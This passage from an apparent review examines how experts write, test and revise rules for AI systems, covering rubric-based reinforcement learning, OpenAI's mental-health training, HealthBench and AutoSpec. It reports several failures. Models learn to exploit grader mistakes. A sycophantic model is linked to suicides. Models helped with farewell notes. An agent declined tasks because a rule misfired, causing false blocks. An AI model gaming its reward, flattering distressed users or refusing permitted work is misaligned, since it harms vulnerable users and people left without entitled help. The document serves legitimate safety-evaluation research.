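Most people could spot these mistakes on a quick read, so having a model draft rules for a person to check seems reasonable, and Xiao and colleagues recommend human review. But the model had already seen examples of the hazards, so this test didn't measure whether it could recognise them, which is often the hard part in a specialised field.

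### Therapists using rules to find errors

Rules can also help experts notice failures. Lee and Teo tested this in *RuleEdit* with nine therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation and 12 less experienced people, mostly students and nurses. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink, and rated the quality of the movement. A neural network gave its own rating, which participants could accept or override.

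The rules came from data rather than the therapists. Each rule used two thresholds to turn a single measurement, such as the distance between the wrist and the head, into a rating. In half the trials, the screen also showed where the three best rules disagreed with the network.

This disagreement was a better warning of errors than the network's own confidence. It scored 0.64 on a measure of how well a signal singles out errors, where 1 is perfect, while signals based on the network's confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.49. A few simple rules can therefore help with unnoticed errors, a problem that ripple-down rules left largely unsolved.

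Without the warnings, participants were right 67.7% of the time on their own and 69.7% after seeing the network's rating. The network was right in 10 of every 14 cases, or 71%, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. With the warnings, their accuracy rose from 67.9% to 82.0%. They also rejected 62% of the network's wrong ratings, compared with 42% without the warnings.

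Among the therapists alone, the warnings clearly helped them make better use of the network, but it is uncertain whether the warnings helped them catch its errors. Their final accuracy was 83.4% with the warnings and 70.2% without, and the clearest change was that they stopped overriding correct ratings. They rejected 56% of wrong ratings with the warnings and 42% without, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since each therapist saw only four wrong ratings in each condition.

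In the second half of the experiment, participants corrected the system by choosing rules and adjusting their thresholds. Before committing a change, they saw a forecast of its effect on performance. In some trials, they also saw a map of how the change would regroup similar patients. Edits made with the map improved the system's performance by 36.4 percentage points for the patient in question, compared with 11.5 points without it. When Lee and Teo applied the edits made with the map across patients, performance fell by 5.1 points. The therapists' edits similarly raised performance by 33.9 points for the same patient but lowered it by 3.0 points across patients.

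A therapist may adjust a threshold because of something specific to one patient, such as leaning forward to make up for a stiff shoulder. The new threshold doesn't record that reason, so it can also be applied to patients who move differently. This is good evidence for keeping an expert's correction narrow until someone has tested it on other cases, though Lee and Teo measured all of these effects after the sessions, not in a working clinic.

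### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

In *Answer Engineering*, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) come closest to the pharmacist's situation because they wrote their rules by hand, drawing on a medical protocol and on mistakes they had seen a model make. Their software monitors the text as the model generates it and intervenes when a sentence breaks a rule.

The rules concern sudden hearing loss. If the cause is damage to the inner ear or nerve, the patient may need steroids quickly. If something is blocking sound on its way to the inner ear, steroids are the wrong treatment. A clinician can tell the two apart by holding a vibrating tuning fork against the patient's forehead. The patient hears it more loudly in the bad ear if there is a blockage, and in the good ear if the inner ear or nerve is damaged.

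The model often got this backwards. One rule therefore applies when the text reports that the sound was louder in the good ear and then concludes that there is a blockage. The software deletes the conclusion, has the model generate several alternatives, and discards any that break the rule. Of the rest, it keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If none passes, it inserts a sentence the rule's author wrote in advance. Other rules standardise terms or add a required statement, for example that the condition needs urgent treatment.

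Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested the rules with the medical model Meditron3-8B on 2,000 artificial cases, half with nerve damage and half with a blockage. An answer counted as correct if it recommended steroids for nerve damage or didn't recommend them for a blockage. When the model reasoned step by step without the rules, it answered 25.1% of the nerve-damage cases and 58.9% of the blockage cases correctly. With the rules, it reached 83.5% and 77.9%.

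The blockage cases improved by 19 points. They should have got worse if the sentence about urgent treatment had worked mainly by nudging the model towards steroids. The large gain in accuracy on nerve damage came from combining the rules. Rejecting bad sentences alone raised accuracy only to 40.3%, and replacing or adding text alone raised it only to 33.7%.

The rules also led the model to wrong answers on 26 of the 251 nerve-damage cases it had answered correctly without them, or about one in ten. In some of the 26, the model recommended sending the patient to a specialist but didn't mention steroids. A doctor might find that acceptable, so the scoring probably overstates the harm somewhat. In others, the repeated corrections led the model to misread the tuning-fork results. The overall improvement hides these cases, but a regression check on previously correct answers would reveal them.

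The test conditions favoured the method. The cases came from a small set of templates, and real patients describe their symptoms less tidily. Meditron3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes without the method. The method needs access to the text as the model generates it, which rules out many commercial models available only over the internet. It also made the nerve-damage cases take 2.8 times as long.

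On average, the software intervened 17 times per nerve-damage case, partly because the model kept repeating the same mistake. In one case, the model opened with a diagnosis before looking at the evidence. The software rejected that opening, and the model's next two attempts did the same thing in slightly different words. The fourth opening was neutral, but in cases like this the model often gave another premature diagnosis a few sentences later. The rules could remove each premature diagnosis but didn't make the model less likely to produce another.

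## Bringing experts' rules into model training

The hearing-loss rules in *Answer Engineering* corrected the model's premature diagnoses but did not reduce its tendency to make them. Training can reduce that tendency because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which words the model is likely to produce next.

### From a judgement to a change in the weights

The process usually starts with a written policy that describes the relevant cases and how good answers differ from bad ones. Experts can then write ideal answers that follow the policy. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers give the model each question and adjust its weights to make the ideal answer more probable. The experts' time limits how many answers the model can learn from.

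Experts can also write a rubric. A grader, usually a second language model, uses it to score answers from the model being trained, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can apply one rubric to any number of answers without more work from the expert. However, the model learns whatever the grader rewards, and the grader may not interpret the rubric as the expert intended.

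*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method from the Chinese company Ant Group, also describes a mixture of the two. The model writes several answers, the grader picks the best, and engineers fine-tune the model on those.

### How a score becomes a reward

Suppose that the pharmacist writes a rubric for the question about apixaban and dental work, and the model writes four answers:

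- Answer A tells the woman to stop her tablets and to let the dentist know that she takes them.
- Answer B declines to discuss medicines and tells her to ask her prescriber before changing anything.
- Answer C tells her to keep taking the tablets, ask her prescriber before changing anything, and let the dentist know.
- Answer D adds a plain explanation of the risk of a clot.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
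|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not advise stopping apixaban | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tells the user to ask the prescriber before changing anything | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the user to let the dentist know | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains plainly why stopping is risky | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward (points divided by 20) | | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues calculate the reward by adding the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and dividing by the sum of all the criteria's weights.

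Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the average for its group, which is 0.70 here. Answer A is 0.55 below the average, so training makes it less probable. Answer D is 0.30 above the average, so training reinforces it most. Answer B is also slightly above average, so the model becomes a little more likely to refuse to discuss medicines. The pharmacist probably didn't intend that, and she would need another criterion that rewards answering the question. If all four answers had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them.

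The weighted average can also reward a dangerous answer. An answer that told the woman to stop her tablets but met the other three criteria would score 0.50. If the other answers in its group scored lower, training would make it more probable. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, warn in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers. They separate required criteria from bonuses and penalties. A ten-point penalty for advising the woman to stop would cancel the answer's credit for the other three criteria.

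### Checking that the grader understands the rule

At Surge AI, the person who writes a criterion grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the grader's verdict flips too. One criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the grader counted the phrase "his heart" as alliteration. A narrower definition of alliteration fixed this. The pharmacist could run the same test by changing "keep taking your tablets" to "skip tomorrow's tablet".

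A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning tends to teach the model to exploit them. If the grader missed the word "skip", for example, the model could learn to give the forbidden advice using that word.

Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The share of criteria it met on tasks it had not seen rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests from other developers rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Most of the training tasks involved business writing, scheduling and similar work, so the study is good evidence that training on experts' criteria can improve a model, but only indirect evidence that it can make one safer.

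### Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards

Companies trained models on written rules before domain experts had much part in writing them. In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles and rewrites those answers. Engineers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count the method among the early efforts to make unspoken standards explicit.

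OpenAI's rule-based rewards followed in 2024. Researchers broke the desired behaviour into short statements that a language model could judge true or false, such as that a refusal contains a brief apology or sounds judgemental. These judgements formed part of the reward. Chen and colleagues call such criteria atomic, because each one concerns only whether something is present, not to what degree.

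The companies' own researchers chose the rules in both methods. That works well enough for the tone of a refusal, which most people can judge, but deciding how to answer someone in the early stages of psychosis takes clinical knowledge.

### The deaths and lawsuits before OpenAI's changes

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose parents saw her mental health worsen in autumn 2024. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. No professional could see those conversations and correct ChatGPT's answers.

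Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* count that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of the cases also involved other companies' models. GPT-4o, then an older ChatGPT model known for agreeing too readily with users, was most associated with the cases. These links don't establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

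The same report counts at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, some filed after OpenAI changed its training in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), by February 2026 a court had combined several of the cases into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had announced more lawsuits.

### What the clinicians did and what OpenAI decided

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It mentions none of the deaths or lawsuits, so an outsider can't trace any rule to a specific failure.

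OpenAI's main tool was a taxonomy for each area, a detailed guide to the features of sensitive conversations and how the model should and shouldn't respond. The emotional reliance taxonomy, for instance, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company also revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The revision makes explicit that models should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may come from mental distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

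In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges his fear but tells him plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It suggests ways to calm down and encourages him to contact a professional, someone he trusts or a crisis line. Comfort alone might have confirmed his delusion, and he might have ended the conversation if the model had only corrected him.

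More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. Each of them did at least one of four jobs:

- writing ideal answers to mental health prompts
- analysing the model's answers from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of answers from different models
- giving general guidance on OpenAI's approach.

OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians did each job, or whether their ideal answers and ratings went directly into training. It says only that it "post-trained" the model, which could mean fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

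External experts reviewed the definitions and policies, but OpenAI wrote the final rules, trained the model and reported the results itself. The pathologist who maintained PEIRS had far more control because the system applied the rules he wrote. A psychiatrist could object to a line in one of OpenAI's taxonomies, but the company would decide. This division of work is reasonable, since somebody has to settle disagreements among 170 people. However, OpenAI did not publish the taxonomies or the clinicians' advice with its results, so nobody outside the company can check how closely they match.

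### The results from October 2025

OpenAI evaluated the new model in three ways. Clinicians rated its answers to difficult conversations, an automated grader scored its answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and the company estimated the change in real use.

| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Number in clinicians' test | Automated score: earlier GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | Traffic estimate: fewer non-compliant answers |
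|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The other two measures use the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the baseline, as does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). This difference in baselines may explain why the gain for suicide and self-harm is the largest in the clinicians' ratings but the smallest in the automated scores. The August model could already have been much better than GPT-4o in that area.

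The clinicians' ratings deserve the most weight because they come from people who treat these conditions, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The figures are also relative, so a 52% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates.

The automated grader checked whether answers complied with OpenAI's taxonomies, which the company had also used to teach the model. The rise in compliance from 27% to 92% therefore shows that the training had its intended effect on hard cases, but not that the taxonomies describe good care. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the remaining 8% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

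The traffic estimates depend on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of these but wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. It also estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would still be about 1.35 million people, based on the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026.

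### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A request for help with letters to relatives is ordinary by itself but alarming if the user wrote an hour earlier that she wanted to die. A rule based only on the latest message would miss the difference. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the model to connect such signals within a conversation.

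OpenAI added safety summaries, which are short factual notes about warning signs from earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes them and the chatbot reads them only when there is a serious safety concern, so the change combines training with an addition at runtime. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention, advised on when the system should create a note, how much earlier context might matter and how long the chatbot should take it into account. Their advice helped set the rule's condition, which takes clinical judgement because an old crisis may or may not be relevant to today's question.

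| Internal test | Improvement in safe answers: suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe answers: harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no sample sizes or starting rates for these figures, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe answers rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note could make the chatbot treat a user as suicidal when she never was, and the average doesn't show how often that would happen. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes rarely make ordinary answers worse.

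OpenAI later claimed that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI again wrote the policies and ran the test itself.

### An outside test of the newer models

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a broader evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

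The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. This supports OpenAI's claim of a real improvement, but other companies' models improved too, so OpenAI's clinician programme can't account for all of it.

Many of the remaining failures began when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about herself, and a few helped with farewell notes. The models may have learned how to answer someone who says she is suicidal without learning to recognise the same risk in a request for writing help.

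The companies Transluce was testing gave it access and anonymised data on real use, under legal agreements it has disclosed in template form. It could test the older models only through the developer API, and the ChatGPT app that most people used may have behaved differently.

### Criteria that experts write in advance

OpenAI had already collected clinicians' criteria on a much larger scale in HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries contributed. The test contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model must answer the user's last message in each. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation, with criteria such as a fact to include or jargon to avoid. Mehta and colleagues put the total at 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

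These rubrics come closer to expert authorship than the taxonomies do, because the grader applies criteria that physicians wrote. But the physicians wrote them for a prepared set of conversations, not in response to failures in use. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5% (about 15 conversations) and psychosis for 0.9% (about three). A model could handle all the psychosis conversations badly with almost no effect on its overall score.

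The number of mental health conversations depends on how researchers define them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) counted 610, with clinicians settling which ones to include. It also notes that AI companies now rely on HealthBench in the documents they publish with new models, which makes the thin coverage of psychosis more serious.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) describes a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the test's 1,215 artificial conversations, or about 344, are emergencies. For each conversation, two experts wrote criteria independently and a third reviewed them. Each behaviour carries between −10 and +10 points according to its clinical importance, so a harmful statement can cancel credit the answer earned elsewhere.

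The clinicians had a larger part in writing these rules than they did in October 2025. OpenAI still designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results. Models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was.

### Finding out why a score is wrong

A good answer can get a low score if the grader misreads the rubric or the rubric contains the wrong criteria. In APTER, which Ant Group's researchers published in August 2026, experts decide what caused a low score before anyone changes the model.

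Practising physicians first wrote 50 general criteria on matters such as correct doses and recognising emergencies. Language models select the criteria relevant to each medical question and turn them into a specific rubric, so physicians don't have to write every rubric themselves. Experts then examine samples of the questions, answers and rubrics, especially where the experts disagree with the grader. Wang and colleagues illustrate the possible faults with four invented maths problems.

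| Where the fault lies | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | The model adds $8 in tax to a $60 price when the tax rate is 8% | Confirms the low score |
| The grader | The grader marks down a correct solution for leaving out an optional step | Corrects the score and keeps the rubric |
| The rubric for this question | The rubric accepts a few examples as proof of a claim about every whole number | Rewrites the rubric |
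| The underlying criterion | The criterion demands at least three calculation steps, although fewer would do | Rewrites the criterion |

The third example shows why experts should also check good scores. The grader gave full marks to a worthless proof because the rubric required nothing better, and training on that reward would have encouraged the model to write more proofs like it.

How far a correction spreads depends on which of the last two faults it addresses. Suppose a rubric penalises an answer for helping a user pause apixaban on her prescriber's instructions. If only that rubric fails to account for the instructions, the physician can rewrite it. If the general criterion defines every pause in treatment as harmful, the same fault will appear in rubrics for other drugs, and the physician needs to change the criterion. Wang and colleagues change the criteria only between training runs,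 because they count how often the model fails each one and a change halfway through would make the counts meaningless.

Those counts also guide training. When the model has failed a criterion at least 75% of the time in enough separate training steps, the system pauses reinforcement learning, fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's answers that meet the criterion, and then resumes. A missed drug interaction and a missed allergy can count towards the same weakness even though they come from different questions.

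On HealthBench, the method raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 44.9 to 60.3. Its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, rose only from 63.9 to 64.0. The model probably learned to give more complete and careful answers without learning much more medicine. Wang and colleagues also used 500 of the HealthBench conversations to choose which version of the model to report, which slightly inflates the HealthBench score.

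A smaller comparison tests the experts' contribution more directly. Reinforcement learning with rubrics based on the physicians' criteria produced a score of 50.5 on those 500 conversations, compared with 47.3 for rubrics that did not draw on a shared set of expert criteria. The physicians' criteria may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets of rubrics were produced in different ways and each score comes from a single training run. Wang and colleagues did not compare training with and without the experts' diagnoses of faulty scores, so it is still unknown how much those diagnoses improve the trained model.

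## How rules are revised and retired

Ant Group's physicians rewrite a criterion when it turns out to reward the wrong thing. A rule that was right when an expert wrote it can also become wrong later.

### Why a correct rule goes wrong

Experts write rules to prevent a particular model's mistakes, but companies often replace their models, which can make a rule unnecessary. *Cortex* (2026) measured how much a small set of rules and checklists helped a coding agent. The set raised the agent's pass rate on the relevant tasks by 66.7 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the researchers had used to develop it. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 already passed 88.9% of those tasks without the set, so the set added only 5.6 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. An unneeded rule can still cause false blocks.

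The software around the model changes too. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked the built-in instructions of several coding agents. One update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaced the definitions of 18 tools with a single tool for finding them. Claude Code's policy on writing comments changed five times. A rule that a developer wrote to counteract one of those policies might contradict the next.

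Professional standards also change. If new trials led dentists to recommend briefly pausing apixaban before more procedures, the pharmacist's rule would start blocking correct answers. Rerunning the old test cases wouldn't reveal this, because their verdicts would still reflect the old standard.

A new rule can also conflict with an older one. Suppose somebody later tells the assistant to answer questions about missed doses directly. For a user who has missed a dose of apixaban, that contradicts the pharmacist's rule to refer the user to the prescriber. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call the general problem harness-level forgetting. The harness is everything around the model, such as its instructions, stored memories and tools. Changing one part of it can make the assistant fail where it previously answered correctly, even with the same model.

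### Precision, recall and F1

A revision often trades false blocks against missed cases, so anyone judging it needs to count both. Suppose the pharmacist checks 1,000 answers about blood thinners and finds that 50 are harmful. Her rule blocks 60 answers, 40 of them harmful, so it produces 20 false blocks and 10 missed cases.

- **Precision** is the share of blocked answers that were harmful: 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. False blocks lower it.
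- **Recall** is the share of harmful answers that the rule blocked: 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. Missed cases lower it.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two rates.

A rule that blocked all 1,000 answers would have perfect recall but a precision of only 5%, and its F1 would be about 0.10.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a safety rule. A rule with 80% precision and 67% recall would also score 0.73, but it would miss a third of the harmful answers instead of a fifth. If a missed case can cause a stroke and a false block means the user has to make a phone call, the pharmacist should prefer the rule with higher recall.

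### How AutoSpec revises experts' rules

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use F1 to revise rules automatically. Their program, AutoSpec, starts from rules that experts wrote for an agent. It also needs recordings of the agent at work, each of which a person has labelled safe or unsafe. It then repeats five steps:

1. It applies the current rules to every recording. A recording counts as blocked if any rule fires on any action in it.
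2. It collects the false blocks and the missed cases.
3. It looks for conditions that separate those two groups. The conditions come from a prepared library of 16 to 24 per field, such as whether a command destroys files or a robot is carrying liquid. A logic solver searches for the simplest combination that is true of every missed case and of no false block.
4. It turns the conditions into edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or add a separate rule. AutoSpec also tries several edits together, because fixing a missed case can cause new false blocks.
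5. It scores each edited set of rules on the labelled recordings and keeps the one with the highest F1, using precision to break ties.

The program stops when no edit improves the score, when the score reaches a target, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a rule that blocks any command that deletes files. The rule also blocks the harmless deletion of temporary files, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule doesn't catch `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that deletes a whole folder, so AutoSpec adds a second rule to block it.

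The second rule has no exception for temporary files, so the agent can no longer use the function to clear a temporary folder. As in a ripple-down tree, an exception applies only to the rule it belongs to. AutoSpec could not repair the rule without a recording of the new false block.

### AutoSpec's results and limits

Ma and colleagues tested the program on 291 recordings, 191 from an agent that runs code and 100 from a simulated household robot. The experts' original rules for the code agent blocked too much, while those for the robot blocked too little.

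| Agent | Rules | False blocks | Missed cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Experts' | 31 | 1 | 54.4% | 97.4% | 0.70 |
| Code | AutoSpec's | 2 | 0 | 96.0% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Robot | Experts' | 0 | 35 | 100% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Robot | AutoSpec's | 4 | 3 | 92.5% | 94.2% | 0.93 |

False blocks fell by 94% for the code agent. For the robot, they rose from none to four, which seems acceptable given the 32 additional unsafe tasks caught. Without the logic solver, F1 for the code agent was 0.48, lower than with the experts' unrevised rules.

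The scores in the table are probably too high for new tasks. Ma and colleagues say they come from recordings that AutoSpec hadn't used to revise the rules, but the robot's counts include all 52 unsafe recordings in the collection, which would leave none for the revisions. In a separate test, AutoSpec revised the rules using 70% of the recordings. On the other 30%, the revised rules had an F1 of 0.96 for code and 0.84 for the robot. For the robot, one in five blocks was false, and the rules missed one in nine unsafe tasks.

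About half of the recordings were unsafe, which also inflates precision. In the table, AutoSpec's rules blocked four of the robot's 48 safe tasks, or about 8%. If only one task in 100 were unsafe in real use, then at the same error rates, roughly nine out of ten blocked tasks would be safe.

AutoSpec treats every label as correct. Ma and colleagues expect labels to come partly from users who approve or reject an agent's actions as it works. A user who approves a dangerous deletion out of habit labels it safe, and AutoSpec may then write an exception for it.

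It can also build rules only from conditions already in the library. If nobody has written a condition that recognises temporary files, adding labels won't produce an exception for them, though any remaining errors show experts where a condition is missing. For the pharmacist's rules, someone would first have to write and test conditions such as "the prescriber has already told the user to pause".

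People can read the revised rules, so an expert could review them before they take effect. Ten practitioners who build or run machine-learning systems rated AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, compared with 2.73 for a language model that classified the same recordings. A pharmacist who doesn't program might find the notation harder than they did.

### Testing whether old fixes still matter

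None of AutoSpec's edits removes a whole rule, so it can't retire one that the agent no longer needs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested whether some old fixes were still necessary. The study covers one person's repository of documents and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three AI agents edited daily for six weeks.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures. The largest group, 48 failures, involved documents with statements that had become untrue as other files changed. Thirty-five of these 48 came from one day of audits. Only ten failures involved a risky action or a threat to private data, so the study is indirect evidence about safety rules.

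For 57 of the failures, the fix was only to correct the document or record. Another 38 led to code, such as an automatic check, and 23 led to a new or edited written rule. The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix. The recurrence rate among the known cases is an overestimate, because a failure could count as recurring after a day but needed a full week to count as gone.

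For five of the failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made one copy of the repository as it stood just before the fix and another with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in documents after adding a new item | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
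| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping out recent notes with a reset command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

Three of the failures never appeared, even without the fix, but this is weak evidence for removing their rules. A written ban on long dashes stayed in both copies, and the agent never tried the reset command. Only the test with the reversed decision shows the agent avoiding a mistake without the rule against it. With only three runs, about a third of such tests would also miss a failure that still happened 30% of the time. The original failures also involved different models and tools, so improvements in the model may not explain why they disappeared.

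The agent declined the last task every time because an unrelated rule required it to question non-essential work when a deadline was close. It was working in an old copy of the repository but took the date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines in the copy looked imminent. The same rule stopped one of the runs with the old totals. In both cases the agent followed the rule correctly, but the rule caused false blocks because the agent's surroundings had changed.

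The block on dangerous commands stopped a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and it missed the reset command when certain options came before the word "reset".

### Why rule files keep growing

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers who use AI coding tools. Of these, 78% said they change their rules to correct the AI's errors, and 48% said they add rules when it makes a mistake. But when Cai and colleagues classified the reasons for 504 rule changes in the histories of software projects, they found that only 32 corrected an AI error. Twenty-two of those 32 added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. Only nine of the 504 changes removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

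Developers rarely changed their security rules, and when they did, they deleted the rule 62% of the time. Cai and colleagues think developers give up on vague security instructions and rely on dedicated testing tools instead. If so, deleting the rule may do no harm, but anyone reading the file later can't tell whether another safeguard replaced it.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions for coding agents through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over its lifetime. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that each removed at least three-quarters of a file. The files then started growing again. However, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that four in ten files had only one recorded change.

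The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely people were to delete it. If people mainly deleted outdated instructions, older ones should have been more likely to go. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to remove it. Testing doesn't easily show which instructions are safe to remove, because two may prevent the same failure, which then returns only when both are gone. A complete test would have to try every combination of instructions, and the median file, with 39 instructions, has about 550 billion.

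To test this explanation, Chakrabarti had AI models maintain a set of instructions for another model over 51 rounds. When the models recorded the reason for each instruction and read it in later rounds, the set ended up 1.4% larger than a reference set. Without recorded reasons, it ended up 211% larger. Both versions met 44% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions did not help meet more of them. The requirements covered features such as word counts and the number of paragraphs, which are much easier to check than medical advice.

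A limit on length doesn't solve the problem either. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the main rule file after it reached 3,543 words, and by the end of the study it was down to 1,435 words. But many rules had moved to other files, and the total across all files rose from 4,921 words to 15,122 over the six weeks, despite a manual clean-up that cut it by about a third.

### Checking a revision before it takes effect

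Regression checks have some direct experimental support. Kang and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that revised its own instructions and memories while it learned simulated household tasks. One version rejected any revision that broke a stored case the agent had handled correctly, and the other ignored those cases. With the check, average performance on earlier tasks fell by 2.6% from its best level, compared with 10.9% without it. The final success rates were almost the same, at 61.7% and 63.0%. The check didn't prevent all the losses, probably because the stored cases were only a sample of what the agent could do.

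Agent Gym similarly tests a proposed rule on other cases before the expert approves it. *VEPA* (2026), a system that revises safety rules for agents, gives its rule-editing model a list of cases to repair and a list of cases to preserve. If the available information can't distinguish a case on one list from a case on the other, the model has to explain the problem. Such an explanation might show the pharmacist that the software doesn't record whether a user has spoken to her prescriber.

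The labels also need checking. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so an approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a stronger model judges each conversation without seeing whether the existing rules blocked it. Where the model and the rules disagree, an independent review decides which is right before anyone counts an error. The program that proposes changes can't alter the labels or approve its own proposals.

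The more tasks a rule change affects, the more evidence it needs. The instructions in *SafeCoEvo* (2026) forbid changing the general policy for interpreting safety warnings because of a single false block or missed case. That is sensible for a policy that affects every task, but a pharmacist who sees one dangerous answer shouldn't wait for a second before adding a narrow rule.

### Owners, reasons and retests

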